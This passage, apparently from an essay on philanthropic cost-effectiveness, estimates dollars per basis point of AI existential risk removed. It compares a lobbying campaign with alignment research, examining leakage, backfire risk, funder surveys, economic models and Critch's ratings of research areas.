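Halving any of the first four inputs halves the result, so the inputs that matter most are the ones a funder knows least about. The next table changes one input at a time from the values above. The ranges are again illustrative.

| Input | Pessimistic value | Cost per basis point | Optimistic value | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 5% | $57 million | 20% | $14 million |
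| Share through the process | 15% | $133 million | 90% | $22 million |
| Proportional cut | 1% | $143 million | 20% | $7 million |
| Chance the money makes it work | 0.1% | $571 million | 10% | $6 million |
| Leakage | 95% | $286 million | 10% | $16 million |

The total risk affects the cost less than any other input in this table, although people argue about it most. Varying the chance that the money makes the difference changes the cost a hundredfold. The cost is about $267 billion per basis point with all inputs at their pessimistic values, and about $310,000 with all at their optimistic values.

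Unlike the other factors, leakage matters most when it is high, so the same reduction helps more. Reducing it from 50% to 40% improves the result by a fifth, while reducing it from 95% to 85% triples it. A funder whose project has high leakage may therefore gain more by extending the rule to a few more companies or countries than by spending the same money on lobbying.

### A chance of making things worse

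A campaign can also increase the risk. A law might hold back the most careful company while a reckless one catches up, or a clumsy campaign might turn a political party against all regulation of AI. To include this possibility, subtract a second term:

risk added = total risk × share through the process × proportional increase if it backfires × chance the money makes it backfire

Suppose the campaign has a 0.5% chance of raising the risk from the process by 5%. That adds 0.175 basis points of expected risk, half of what the campaign was expected to remove, so the cost doubles to $57 million per basis point. If the chance of backfiring is 1%, the expected benefit is zero.

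The second term has no discount for leakage, because a rival who takes over a restrained company's business doesn't repair the damage from a discredited campaign. When leakage is high, a smaller chance of backfiring is therefore enough to cancel the benefit. With 90% leakage, a 0.2% chance is enough. Some harms would leak too, and a funder who expects that can multiply the second term by a separate leakage factor.

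### Where the inputs come from

Medical researchers would measure an intervention's effect with a randomized trial. We can't do that for extinction risk, because it would mean funding a law in some worlds but not others and comparing how many went extinct. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which the organisation SoGive commissioned and which was published in 2026, some years after it was written, lists trials among the possible ways to set a funding threshold but marks them as impossible. Each input to the cost-effectiveness calculation therefore needs its own substitute for trial evidence.

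The first two inputs can come from surveys, and only their product matters. The surveys discussed earlier suggested that between 0.75 and 6 percentage points of risk arise through harmful processes. With the other inputs unchanged, the campaign costs $267 million per basis point at the low end of that range and $33 million at the high end. With Critch's figure of 50 percentage points, it would cost $4 million.

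The proportional cut is easier to estimate from something the law would visibly change, such as the two-month delay that the AI Futures Project expects from a 60–90-day waiting period. If a funder believes that a year's delay would cut the risk from the race by 12%, and that shorter delays help in proportion, a two-month delay would cut it by 2%. The 12% is still a judgement, but it is easier to debate than the effect of "a good law".

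The fourth input is how much the intervention raises the probability of success. Suppose a bill has a 10% chance of passing without the campaign and a 14% chance with it, and that a law has a 50% chance of being properly enforced. The campaign then raises the chance of a working law from 5% to 7%, or by 2 percentage points. A funder who used 7% instead of 2% would overstate the benefit by a factor of 3.5. The record of similar bills is a useful check on the estimated chance of passing without the campaign.

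To assess leakage, the funder can list everyone who could take over the restrained work and identify those the rule would not cover. After a law takes effect, auditors can look for leakage directly, for example by checking whether research computing has moved to exempt companies.

Finally, the cost should include everything the project uses. If two other donors each add $10 million to the same campaign, and it needs all $30 million to have the 2% effect, the cost is $86 million per basis point. The costs of complying with the law belong in a separate calculation of whether the law is good for society, since the donor doesn't pay them.

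### How estimates go wrong

A foundation that funds both alignment and coordination work and adds up their separate benefits double-counts the risk that both reduce. Two groups that campaign for the same law can make the same mistake if each claims full credit for passing it. It is safer to estimate the benefit of the whole portfolio first, then estimate how much smaller it would be without each grant.

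Another mistake is to ignore whether someone else would have paid anyway. If there was a 60% chance that another foundation would have funded the campaign in full, the grant's expected effect is only 40% of 0.35 basis points, or 0.14, at $71 million per basis point. But the other foundation can now spend its $10 million elsewhere. If it would spend the money on something that removes 0.2 basis points, the estimate should also include 60% of that, or 0.12. The total is then 0.26 basis points, at $38 million per basis point.

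Inputs that range over orders of magnitude are difficult to average. Suppose the chance that the money works is equally likely to be 0.02%, 0.2% or 2%. The campaign then removes 0.0035, 0.035 or 0.35 basis points. There are three plausible ways to summarise this:

| Method | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|
| Divide the cost by the average risk removed | $77 million |
| Use the middle case | $286 million |
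| Average the three costs per basis point | $1.06 billion |

The first is right for a funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible on average. But 90% of that average comes from the most optimistic case, so the funder is mostly betting on the 2%. Reporting all three cases along with the average makes this clear.

Multiplying averages also gives the wrong answer when the inputs are related. For example, a weak law is easier to pass than a strong one. Suppose the campaign is equally likely to end up fighting for a weak law, with a 3.6% chance of success and a 1% cut in risk, or a strong law, with a 0.4% chance and a 9% cut. The average chance is still 2% and the average cut still 5%. But with either law, the expected cut is only 36% of the product of those averages, so the cost per basis point rises from $29 million to $79 million.

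When funders compare many projects, the one with the highest estimate is often the one they have overestimated most. If ten equally good projects have estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the top one will look about five times as good as it is. One remedy is to lower the highest estimates, especially those based on the least evidence.

Even the units of an estimate can be unclear. In one estimate of the benefits of improving the world's most powerful institutions, $100 million a year was supposed to lower existential risk by about one percentage point. A reader asked whether that meant ten years of spending, a century of spending, or a century of spending on each of ten institutions. The cost per basis point would be $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion respectively.

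### What donors said they would pay

In November 2021, a researcher asked members of the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, how many dollars they would trade for a 0.01% reduction in existential risk. This included the risk of any catastrophe that would permanently destroy more than half of the future's potential value, not only extinction. The highest answer was about three million times the lowest.

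| Reasoning | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|
| Assume that grants against existential risk are 10–100 times as good as global health grants | $34–340 million |
| Work back from a project that funders had come to consider worthwhile | About $100 million |
| Make a rough gut estimate | About $1 billion |
| Value each life at the $5,000 it costs to save one elsewhere | $3.5 billion |
| Use a deliberately conservative estimate for pandemic research | $20 billion |
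| Value each year of life at $10,000 and discount the future by 3% a year | $333 billion |
| Do the same with a discount rate of 0.01% | $100 trillion |

Most of the disagreement between these figures arises because they measure different things. The larger ones mainly estimate what a basis point is worth, and the smaller ones estimate what a donor with limited money should have to pay for it. Even if a basis point is worth $3.5 billion, a donor who paid that much when other projects could achieve the same reduction for $100 million would waste most of the money.

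The researcher who asked the question was comfortable funding projects at $100 million if the estimate was robust, leaned against funding them at $1 billion, and opposed funding them well above $10 billion. By September 2022, the researcher described these figures as off-the-cuff and worried that others would copy them. The participant who arrived at $34–340 million had warned from the start that the method was wrong because it assumed the cost-effectiveness it was supposed to find. Agreement between such figures is therefore weak evidence. These prices also reflect how much money the movement had in 2021.

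Another tentative range runs from $5.4 million to $3 billion. At the lower price, donors concerned with existential risk could eliminate the risk by spending everything they had. The upper price is based on the most humanity could plausibly mobilise against such a threat. The campaign for a law falls within this range at either level of leakage. But the top of the range is more than 500 times the bottom, so the range can rule out terrible projects but can't identify good ones.

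### Counting research instead of risk

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years rather than basis points. One such year is a year of work done today by an average machine learning research scientist on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to trick). Work counts for less if the topic is less relevant, the researcher is less able or the work starts later.

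The simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would then work for 58 years, which gives an average of 1.16 research years per student. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. The programme therefore produces 11.6 research years, or 58 per $1 million. The models then include more realistic details, one group at a time. The table shows two programmes at each stage.

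| Details added | Research stipends, years per $1 million | University student group, years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Actual costs and number of students | 560 | 520 |
| Chance of becoming a researcher, and in what role | 2,600 | 470 |
| Ability and relevance of topic | 18,000 | 2,800 |
| Productivity, leaving the field, and discounting later research | 340 | 140 |

The last step divides the figure for stipends by more than 50. Much of this reduction comes from a 20% annual discount rate, which treats research as 20% less valuable for each year it is delayed and so lowers the estimates for programmes whose students are years from finishing their training. The student group ranks first of the four student programmes at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones.

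According to the models' documentation, most of the assumptions are first-pass guesses, often made second-hand after a short moment of thought. A donor can still use the models to see which assumptions would change a choice between two training programmes. The models are little help in judging a campaign for a law, because they count only years of technical safety research, and even excellent work on drafting a treaty produces none.

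The same approach could work for process-level projects if it used a different unit, such as months of delay or the share of leading developers under independent audit. Donors could then check a project's results within a few years. They would still need to decide how many basis points a month of delay is worth before comparing delay with other outcomes.

### Simulating rare successes

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released a broader model in 2023 that compares work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range for each uncertain input. The software draws 150,000 random combinations of inputs and calculates the benefit per $1,000 spent for each combination, in units equivalent to a year of healthy human life.

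The software also randomly selects whether a project succeeds, does nothing or backfires. Its placeholder settings for a very large project on AI misalignment give a 97.3% chance of no effect. If there is an effect, it has a 30% chance of being harmful, so the probability of success is about 1.9%. The 2% in the example above is generous by that standard, because it applies to a far smaller project, a $10 million campaign.

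The model shows donors how unstable such calculations are. When it includes a long future, the average benefit of existential risk work swings between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilises only after billions of samples. This is because the work rarely changes the outcome. The campaign for a law, for example, removes 0.35 basis points of risk, so it would prevent a catastrophe in only about 5 of 150,000 simulated futures. If one of those futures contains a civilisation spread across the galaxy, it dominates the result.

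Most of the value in the model depends on how long humanity survives and how fast it settles space. These assumptions matter when a donor compares reducing AI risk with preventing malaria, but they mostly cancel out when two projects reduce the same extinction risk. They also matter when one project prevents extinction and the other prevents a lasting loss of human influence.

Rethink Priorities says the model doesn't cover projects to improve institutional decision-making, so it leaves out much process-level work. The software also draws each input independently, so it wouldn't account for the link between how strong a law is and how hard it is to pass unless a user built that link in.

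### How much society should pay

Economists have estimated how much safety is worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the roughly $10 million that US agencies use as the value of saving one life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per person. Avoiding one basis point (0.01%) of risk is worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the US population, excluding any benefit to foreigners and future generations.

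In Jones's main case, AI poses a one-off 1% risk of extinction in ten years. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could eliminate more than half. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year. Across 10 million runs of the model with different inputs, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the runs favor spending nothing because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. Even 1% of GDP would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

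These recommendations look too high by the paper's own figures, at least in its March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $136,000 per American. It would lower each person's risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life. The equations appear to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. If all ten years' costs count, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero.

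The value of $340 billion per basis point doesn't depend on those equations, so the basic argument for spending on cheap ways to reduce risk still holds. But Jones had to assume how well the spending works. In his main case, the first basis point costs about $900 billion, about 30,000 times the cost in the campaign example. Neither cost is a measurement. Jones gives donors an upper limit on what safety is worth to Americans, but no evidence that any particular project makes them safer.

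Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a planner who wants the best for humanity and must decide whether to develop AI that could do all human work. They expect competition to push companies into handing decisions to AI, and they mention the Production Web as one way a misaligned AI might reshape the economy. In their model, the economy grows 30% a year if all goes well, and everyone dies at once if the AI is misaligned.

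In Growiec and Prettner's main case, the planner accepts this gamble only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. That limit depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which they describe with a parameter set at 1.5. If the parameter is 1, where there is no ceiling on how good life can get, the planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction. If it is 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

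The acceptable risk also depends on how far current consumption is above the subsistence level. The published figures match the formulas if current consumption is about 47,000 times that level. If it is only 50 times that level, the acceptable risk in the main case rises from 0.28% to about 9%.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to make the AI safe. With the parameter at 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of all consumption, every year, forever. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because an economy growing 30% a year makes up for a loss of that size in seven or eight years. People would live as they otherwise would have several years earlier, and keep getting richer.

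They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and cite an estimate of about $50 million for 2020. Spending has grown since then, but that sum is tiny compared with most of global consumption. However, the calculation gives the value of removing the whole risk and doesn't estimate how much risk the next $10 million would remove, so the planner's willingness to pay would be the same even if every available project were useless.

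## Comparing the result with work on particular AI systems

A campaign that costs $29 million per basis point is a good use of money only if nothing better is available. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same $10 million could pay researchers to develop a new method for aligning individual AI systems:

- The total risk from AI is 10%.
- Fixing alignment would remove 90% of that risk, as in the earlier example of overlapping failures.
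- The method would cut the risk from alignment failures by 1% if it worked.
- The money raises the chance of getting a working method by 10 percentage points.
- Leakage is 30%, because firms use some of the gain in safety to release powerful systems earlier.

The formula from the previous section gives

0.10 × 0.90 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.000063

or 0.63 basis points, at about $16 million each. The alignment project therefore removes 1.8 times as much risk as the campaign for a law, which removes 0.35 basis points.

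### The break-even point

Other guesses would reverse the order, so these two figures don't show which kind of work is better. It is more useful to know how far an input would have to move before the projects tied, so the next table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Campaign for a law | Campaign catches up at | Alignment project | Alignment project loses its lead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total risk | 70% | Impossible (126%) | 90% | 50% |
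| Proportional cut | 5% | 9% | 1% | 0.56% |
| Chance the money makes it work | 2% | 3.6% | 10% | 5.6% |
| Leakage | 50% | 10% | 30% | 61% |

The total risk isn't in the table because it multiplies both results equally, so two donors who put it at 1% and 50% can still agree on which project to fund.

The 3.6% is probably the easiest figure to check. If the chance of proper enforcement stays at 50%, the campaign would have to raise the bill's chance of passing from 10% to about 17%, instead of 14%, to break even. People who have worked on similar bills can judge whether that is realistic, even if they have no opinion about the probability of extinction. Smaller improvements would also be enough in combination, such as a 2.5% chance of success with 28% leakage.

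### Does safety research only bring release forward?

The alignment project's leakage is harder to estimate, and Critch and Christiano disagree about it. In the comments under his post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch argued that reliability almost entirely decides when companies release a technology. If so, research that makes AI more reliable mostly leads companies to release it sooner, without making the released system safer. Christiano thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities, and might release a system once its reliability and speed together reach some threshold.

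Leakage depends heavily on what the company counts towards its release threshold. Suppose reliability improves by 3 points a year and speed by 7, and a research advance adds 10 points to reliability. Under Christiano's rule, the company reaches its threshold a year sooner. The released system misses a year of ordinary progress, so it is 7 points more reliable and 7 points slower than it would have been. Three of the 10 points are lost, so leakage is 30%. If only reliability counts, the company releases the system more than three years sooner and it is no more reliable than it would have been, so leakage is 100%.

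With 90% leakage, the alignment project would cost $111 million per basis point, and the campaign would need a 0.5% chance of success to match its cost-effectiveness. With no leakage, those figures would be $11 million and 5.1%. Critch also thinks earlier release is itself harmful because it leaves less time to negotiate treaties.

The two left the question open in 2021, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of what companies know about their own release decisions. Outsiders could still learn something from cases where a company adopted a better safety method. If it then released its next model sooner and had as many incidents as before, leakage was high.

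### Critch's scores for research areas

Critch's 2020 post scored ten areas of AI research from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and neglect. Helpfulness is how much a contribution would reduce existential risk, after allowing for people who would use it for other purposes. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thought necessary, not how few people work on the subject.

| Area | Aim | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
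|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | AI that copes with unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | AI that learns what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several agents together | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | A theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimisation | AI that avoids unintended damage | 4 | 5 | 4 |
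| Human-robot interaction | Machines that work well with people | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | AI that treats people fairly | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | AI whose reasoning people can follow | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI does | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective and deliberately gave no weight to other researchers' opinions. Interpretability ties for first place even though it looks inside one system at a time, so the scores don't simply favour work on groups over work on single systems. Multi-agent reinforcement learning sounds close to the study of RAAPs but scores only 2, because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Machines that became very good at cooperating might also leave people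 out.

The first of two main reasons for the scores is that companies will pay for some of this work anyway. Advertisers and software firms need to know what their customers want, and no company can sell an unreliable product for long. Critch therefore expected preference learning and robustness to advance without help from people worried about extinction.

The second reason is that research can make future regulation feasible. Legislators rarely require something that looks impossible. If a technique is ten years away, a company can plausibly say that nobody could comply with a rule that depends on it. This is much harder to say once computer scientists have published a working version. Critch compared AI developers with drug companies, most of which are not allowed to make synthetic viruses without certification and outside audits. He hoped that research on accountability would lead people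 to expect something similar of AI companies. He valued interpretability partly because institutions that rely on AI could become opaque to one another, making it harder for them to cooperate.

Shah used the second reason to defend one of the lowest-scoring areas. Regulators usually demand that a system have some property described by a vague everyday word, such as "fair". To comply, a developer has to collect judgements about which behaviour counts as fair, train the system on them, and make sure it still behaves fairly in new situations. These steps use preference learning and robustness, the two areas Critch scored at 1.

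Another commenter, Daniel Filan, objected that public demands for regulation are often unjust or ineffective, for example when an industry captures its regulator, and that technical work could do harm by making a bad rule feasible. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands, but still thought an imperfect first law, such as Europe's data protection regulation, was valuable because legislators could improve it later.

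### Who would do the work anyway?

In 2021, Critch restated the first reason as advice about where the next person to enter the field should work. He argued that trillion-dollar companies already want their systems to do what they are told, so one more thinker would add little to that effort and could do more good by working out how AI-using companies and countries can bargain with each other. He said he would change his mind if the companies stopped trying. He didn't ask people already working on alignment to leave it.

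We can test this argument on the earlier example of overlapping failures, in which 6 of the 10 points of risk require both kinds of failure. The next table shows how much risk each $10 million project removes if other people prevent some of the alignment failures first.

| Alignment failures prevented by others | Alignment project | Campaign for a law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 basis points | 0.35 basis points |
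| 50% | 0.32 basis points | 0.20 basis points |
| 90% | 0.06 basis points | 0.08 basis points |

The order reverses when others prevent about 85% of alignment failures, so with these inputs, Critch's argument holds only if the companies come close to solving the problem. The threshold would be lower if the last failures were the hardest to prevent, because the project would then remove less of the remaining alignment risk than the 1% assumed throughout the table.

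Christiano pointed out that the companies in Critch's story try to control their systems and fail. He thought general improvements in coordination usually look less cost-effective than alignment research for solving the alignment problem, but that their help with many other problems adds a great deal to their value. If the campaign also built institutions that removed 0.28 basis points of risk from war or pandemics, it would tie with the alignment project.

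Outside alignment, Christiano most favoured improving institutions directly and making AI better at tasks that help society make good decisions. He doubted that computer scientists were the best people to improve institutions. Shulman was also sceptical of technical research on groups of agents, since aligned systems could do it themselves once they were smart enough. He thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the humans developing AI. Both views are compatible with process-level work like the pacing proposals of 2026, but they favour lawyers and diplomats over multi-agent researchers.

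Kosoy said the comparison depends on how fast each kind of work will advance by default, how hard each is, whether one has to come first, and how bad the world would be if AI served only a small elite. Kosoy was not convinced that Critch had shown that these factors favour coordination.

### Where the money and people have gone

Critch's forecasts run to 2030, but there is already some evidence about them. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), as of 1 November, gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals include some double counting. The 2026 figure includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, which the bulletin also describes as its allocation for catastrophic risks generally. The bulletin's forecasts are also unstable. An earlier edition expected $350 million from the donor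 adviser Longview Philanthropy, and the November edition expects $200 million.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

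Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and bringing people into the field. It also funds governance, and its *Request for Proposals* on that subject, with a deadline in January 2026, typically offered $200,000 to $2 million a year. Nobody has divided these sums between work on particular systems and process-level work.

Several smaller funders are closer to Critch's priorities. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, lists cooperation between advanced AI systems as one of its three AI safety interests. Astralis supports international cooperation in Asia, including China. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, wants speed limits and liability laws for AI. The fund has announced a prize of $5–20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between rival laboratories. Such inspections could become a protective process,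 since each company would have a reason to look for its competitors' failures. Critch sits on the two-person board of the company that runs the fund's grant process, so the fund's priorities aren't independent support for his view.

The staffing figures are rougher. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other AI safety work, such as governance. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The number of technical staff grew about 21% a year over the longer period the analysis covers. One reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing 30–40% a year. If those rates continued, the number of safety researchers per capability researcher would halve in about six years.

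Far fewer people work on gradual disempowerment. In *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on alignment and control, while the number working on many other AI risks is in the tens. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd gives a similarly low figure for a group of problems that includes gradual disempowerment.

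On this evidence, Critch was right about preference learning. Developers now routinely train chatbots on human judgements, without needing charitable funding. AI companies also fund some external alignment research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by Britain's AI Security Institute. But the claim that "companies will fund it anyway" is at best half true, because alignment as a whole is still short of people compared with the AI development that makes it necessary.

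The forecast for multi-agent work should be judged in two parts. Companies have enthusiastically put teams of agents to work, as Critch expected, but Casper and Mindermann found in 2026 that practices for managing such teams safely were among the least developed. Funding and staff numbers can't directly test the remaining forecasts, because Critch's scores measure progress relative to need.

If returns fall in proportion to the number of people already working on a problem, the next person achieves about 33 times as much on a problem with 30 people as on one of equal size and difficulty with 1,000. This doesn't establish that gradual disempowerment is the most cost-effective problem to work on. The count again leaves out people who do similar work under other names, and a problem can have few workers because nobody knows what they should do.

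### How experts rate the options

Todd (2026), in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, looked for measures that would help, or at least do little harm, under many different views of AI. He then looked for the most neglected of these. His list of 11 priorities begins with faster progress on alignment and control. The next four are mostly process-level: outside testing and tracking of computing power, agreed red lines with an off-switch, preparation for an international slowdown, and a balance of power between companies and countries. Gradual disempowerment comes eighth, together with other challenges that would follow the arrival of very capable AI.

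The order of the list isn't an estimate of cost-effectiveness, though Todd does argue that one extra year when AI begins to speed up its own development could reduce risk a lot at little cost. He also warns that every intervention on the list could easily make things worse, which is a reason to include the backfire term in any calculation.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) ran an older survey with more respondents, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They asked 76 experts whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Each range below runs from the risk with the least agreement to the risk with the most.

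| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside checks of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk committees and similar company structures | 59–79% |
| Filtering of dangerous inputs and outputs | 51–84% |
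| Red lines set by a third party | 51–78% |

Uuk and colleagues singled out these eight measures as priorities. Only filtering acts directly on an AI system. The others are rules and institutions that could apply to any developer, although an auditor still has to examine particular models.

This supports protective processes less strongly than it appears to, because the survey assumed that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised them. In the formula, these assumptions set the chance of success to 100% and remove most of the leakage. The experts judged only the proportional cut, and they said whether a measure would work but not how much risk it would remove or what it would cost. Loss of control wasn't one of the four risks, and only 8% of the experts worked in industry.

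80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI among its "core problems" and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities". In its 2025 profile of gradual disempowerment, Cody Fenwick writes that the organisation is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and that the best interventions are unclear. The profile recommends more research first, and governance work once researchers understand the problem better. It also lists reasons to give the problem low priority, including the possibility that advanced AI will help people solve it if they avoid the other dangers.

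### Donors, researchers and governments

A donor should compare what the next grant would achieve in each area, since the average value of a whole field is a poor guide to the effect of more money. Technical alignment has more funders than it used to, including AI companies. But companies can't credibly fund their own critics, so independent audits, incident records and advocacy may depend more on outside money. A donor who likes a campaign can ask whether it exceeds the 3.6% threshold, or an equivalent threshold calculated from better inputs. If nobody knows, a small grant to find out may be worth more than a large grant to either the campaign or an alignment project.

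A researcher has less freedom to switch, because skills and interest don't transfer as easily as money. Shah guessed in 2021 that technical work on alignment was more valuable at the margin than technical work on coordination, all else equal, but he thought this mattered less than which subject the person found more interesting. Critch agreed emphatically. The example supports this view. Its alignment project is 1.8 times as effective as the campaign, so anyone who would be twice as productive on the campaign would do more good there.

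Working on gradual disempowerment doesn't require a background in machine learning. The 80,000 Hours profile also suggests philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science. A co-author of the original paper thinks a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the open questions in 10–20 hours, so testing one's interest takes little time.

A government can pass the law itself. Suppose it has the votes, and the only doubt is the 50% chance of proper enforcement. The same law then removes

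0.10 × 0.70 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.000875

or about 9 basis points, 25 times as much as the donor's campaign. But a government must count what the law costs everyone, including companies that comply and patients who wait longer for a cure. If that comes to $1 billion, the price is $114 million per basis point, which is worse than the alignment project. It is still far below the $340 billion that Jones's method gives as the value of a basis point to Americans. A government in this position should probably do both, since passing the law uses up little of its research budget.

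### When to fund both

At the scale of these examples, the two projects together would remove about 0.98 basis points of risk, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Overlap between their effects matters only when one field is close to solving its half of the problem.

The usual reason to divide money is that the best opportunities run out. Suppose each further $10 million spent on alignment removes 20% less risk than the last. The first three grants remove 0.63, 0.50 and 0.40 basis points, and a fourth would remove 0.32, less than the campaign's 0.35. A donor with $30 million should give it all to alignment, while one with $40 million should also fund the campaign. Large funders reach this point sooner than small ones, and a small donor can reasonably specialise if others cover the rest.

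Funding both kinds of work makes the most sense when one project multiplies the effect of the other. In the earlier model of ten firms, an alignment method did about 40 times as much good when all ten firms used it as when only one did. A rule requiring every firm to use the method could produce most of that extra benefit, but legislators can't require the method until someone has developed it. In such a case, a donor should assess the method and the rule as one project, because crediting each with the full benefit would count it twice.
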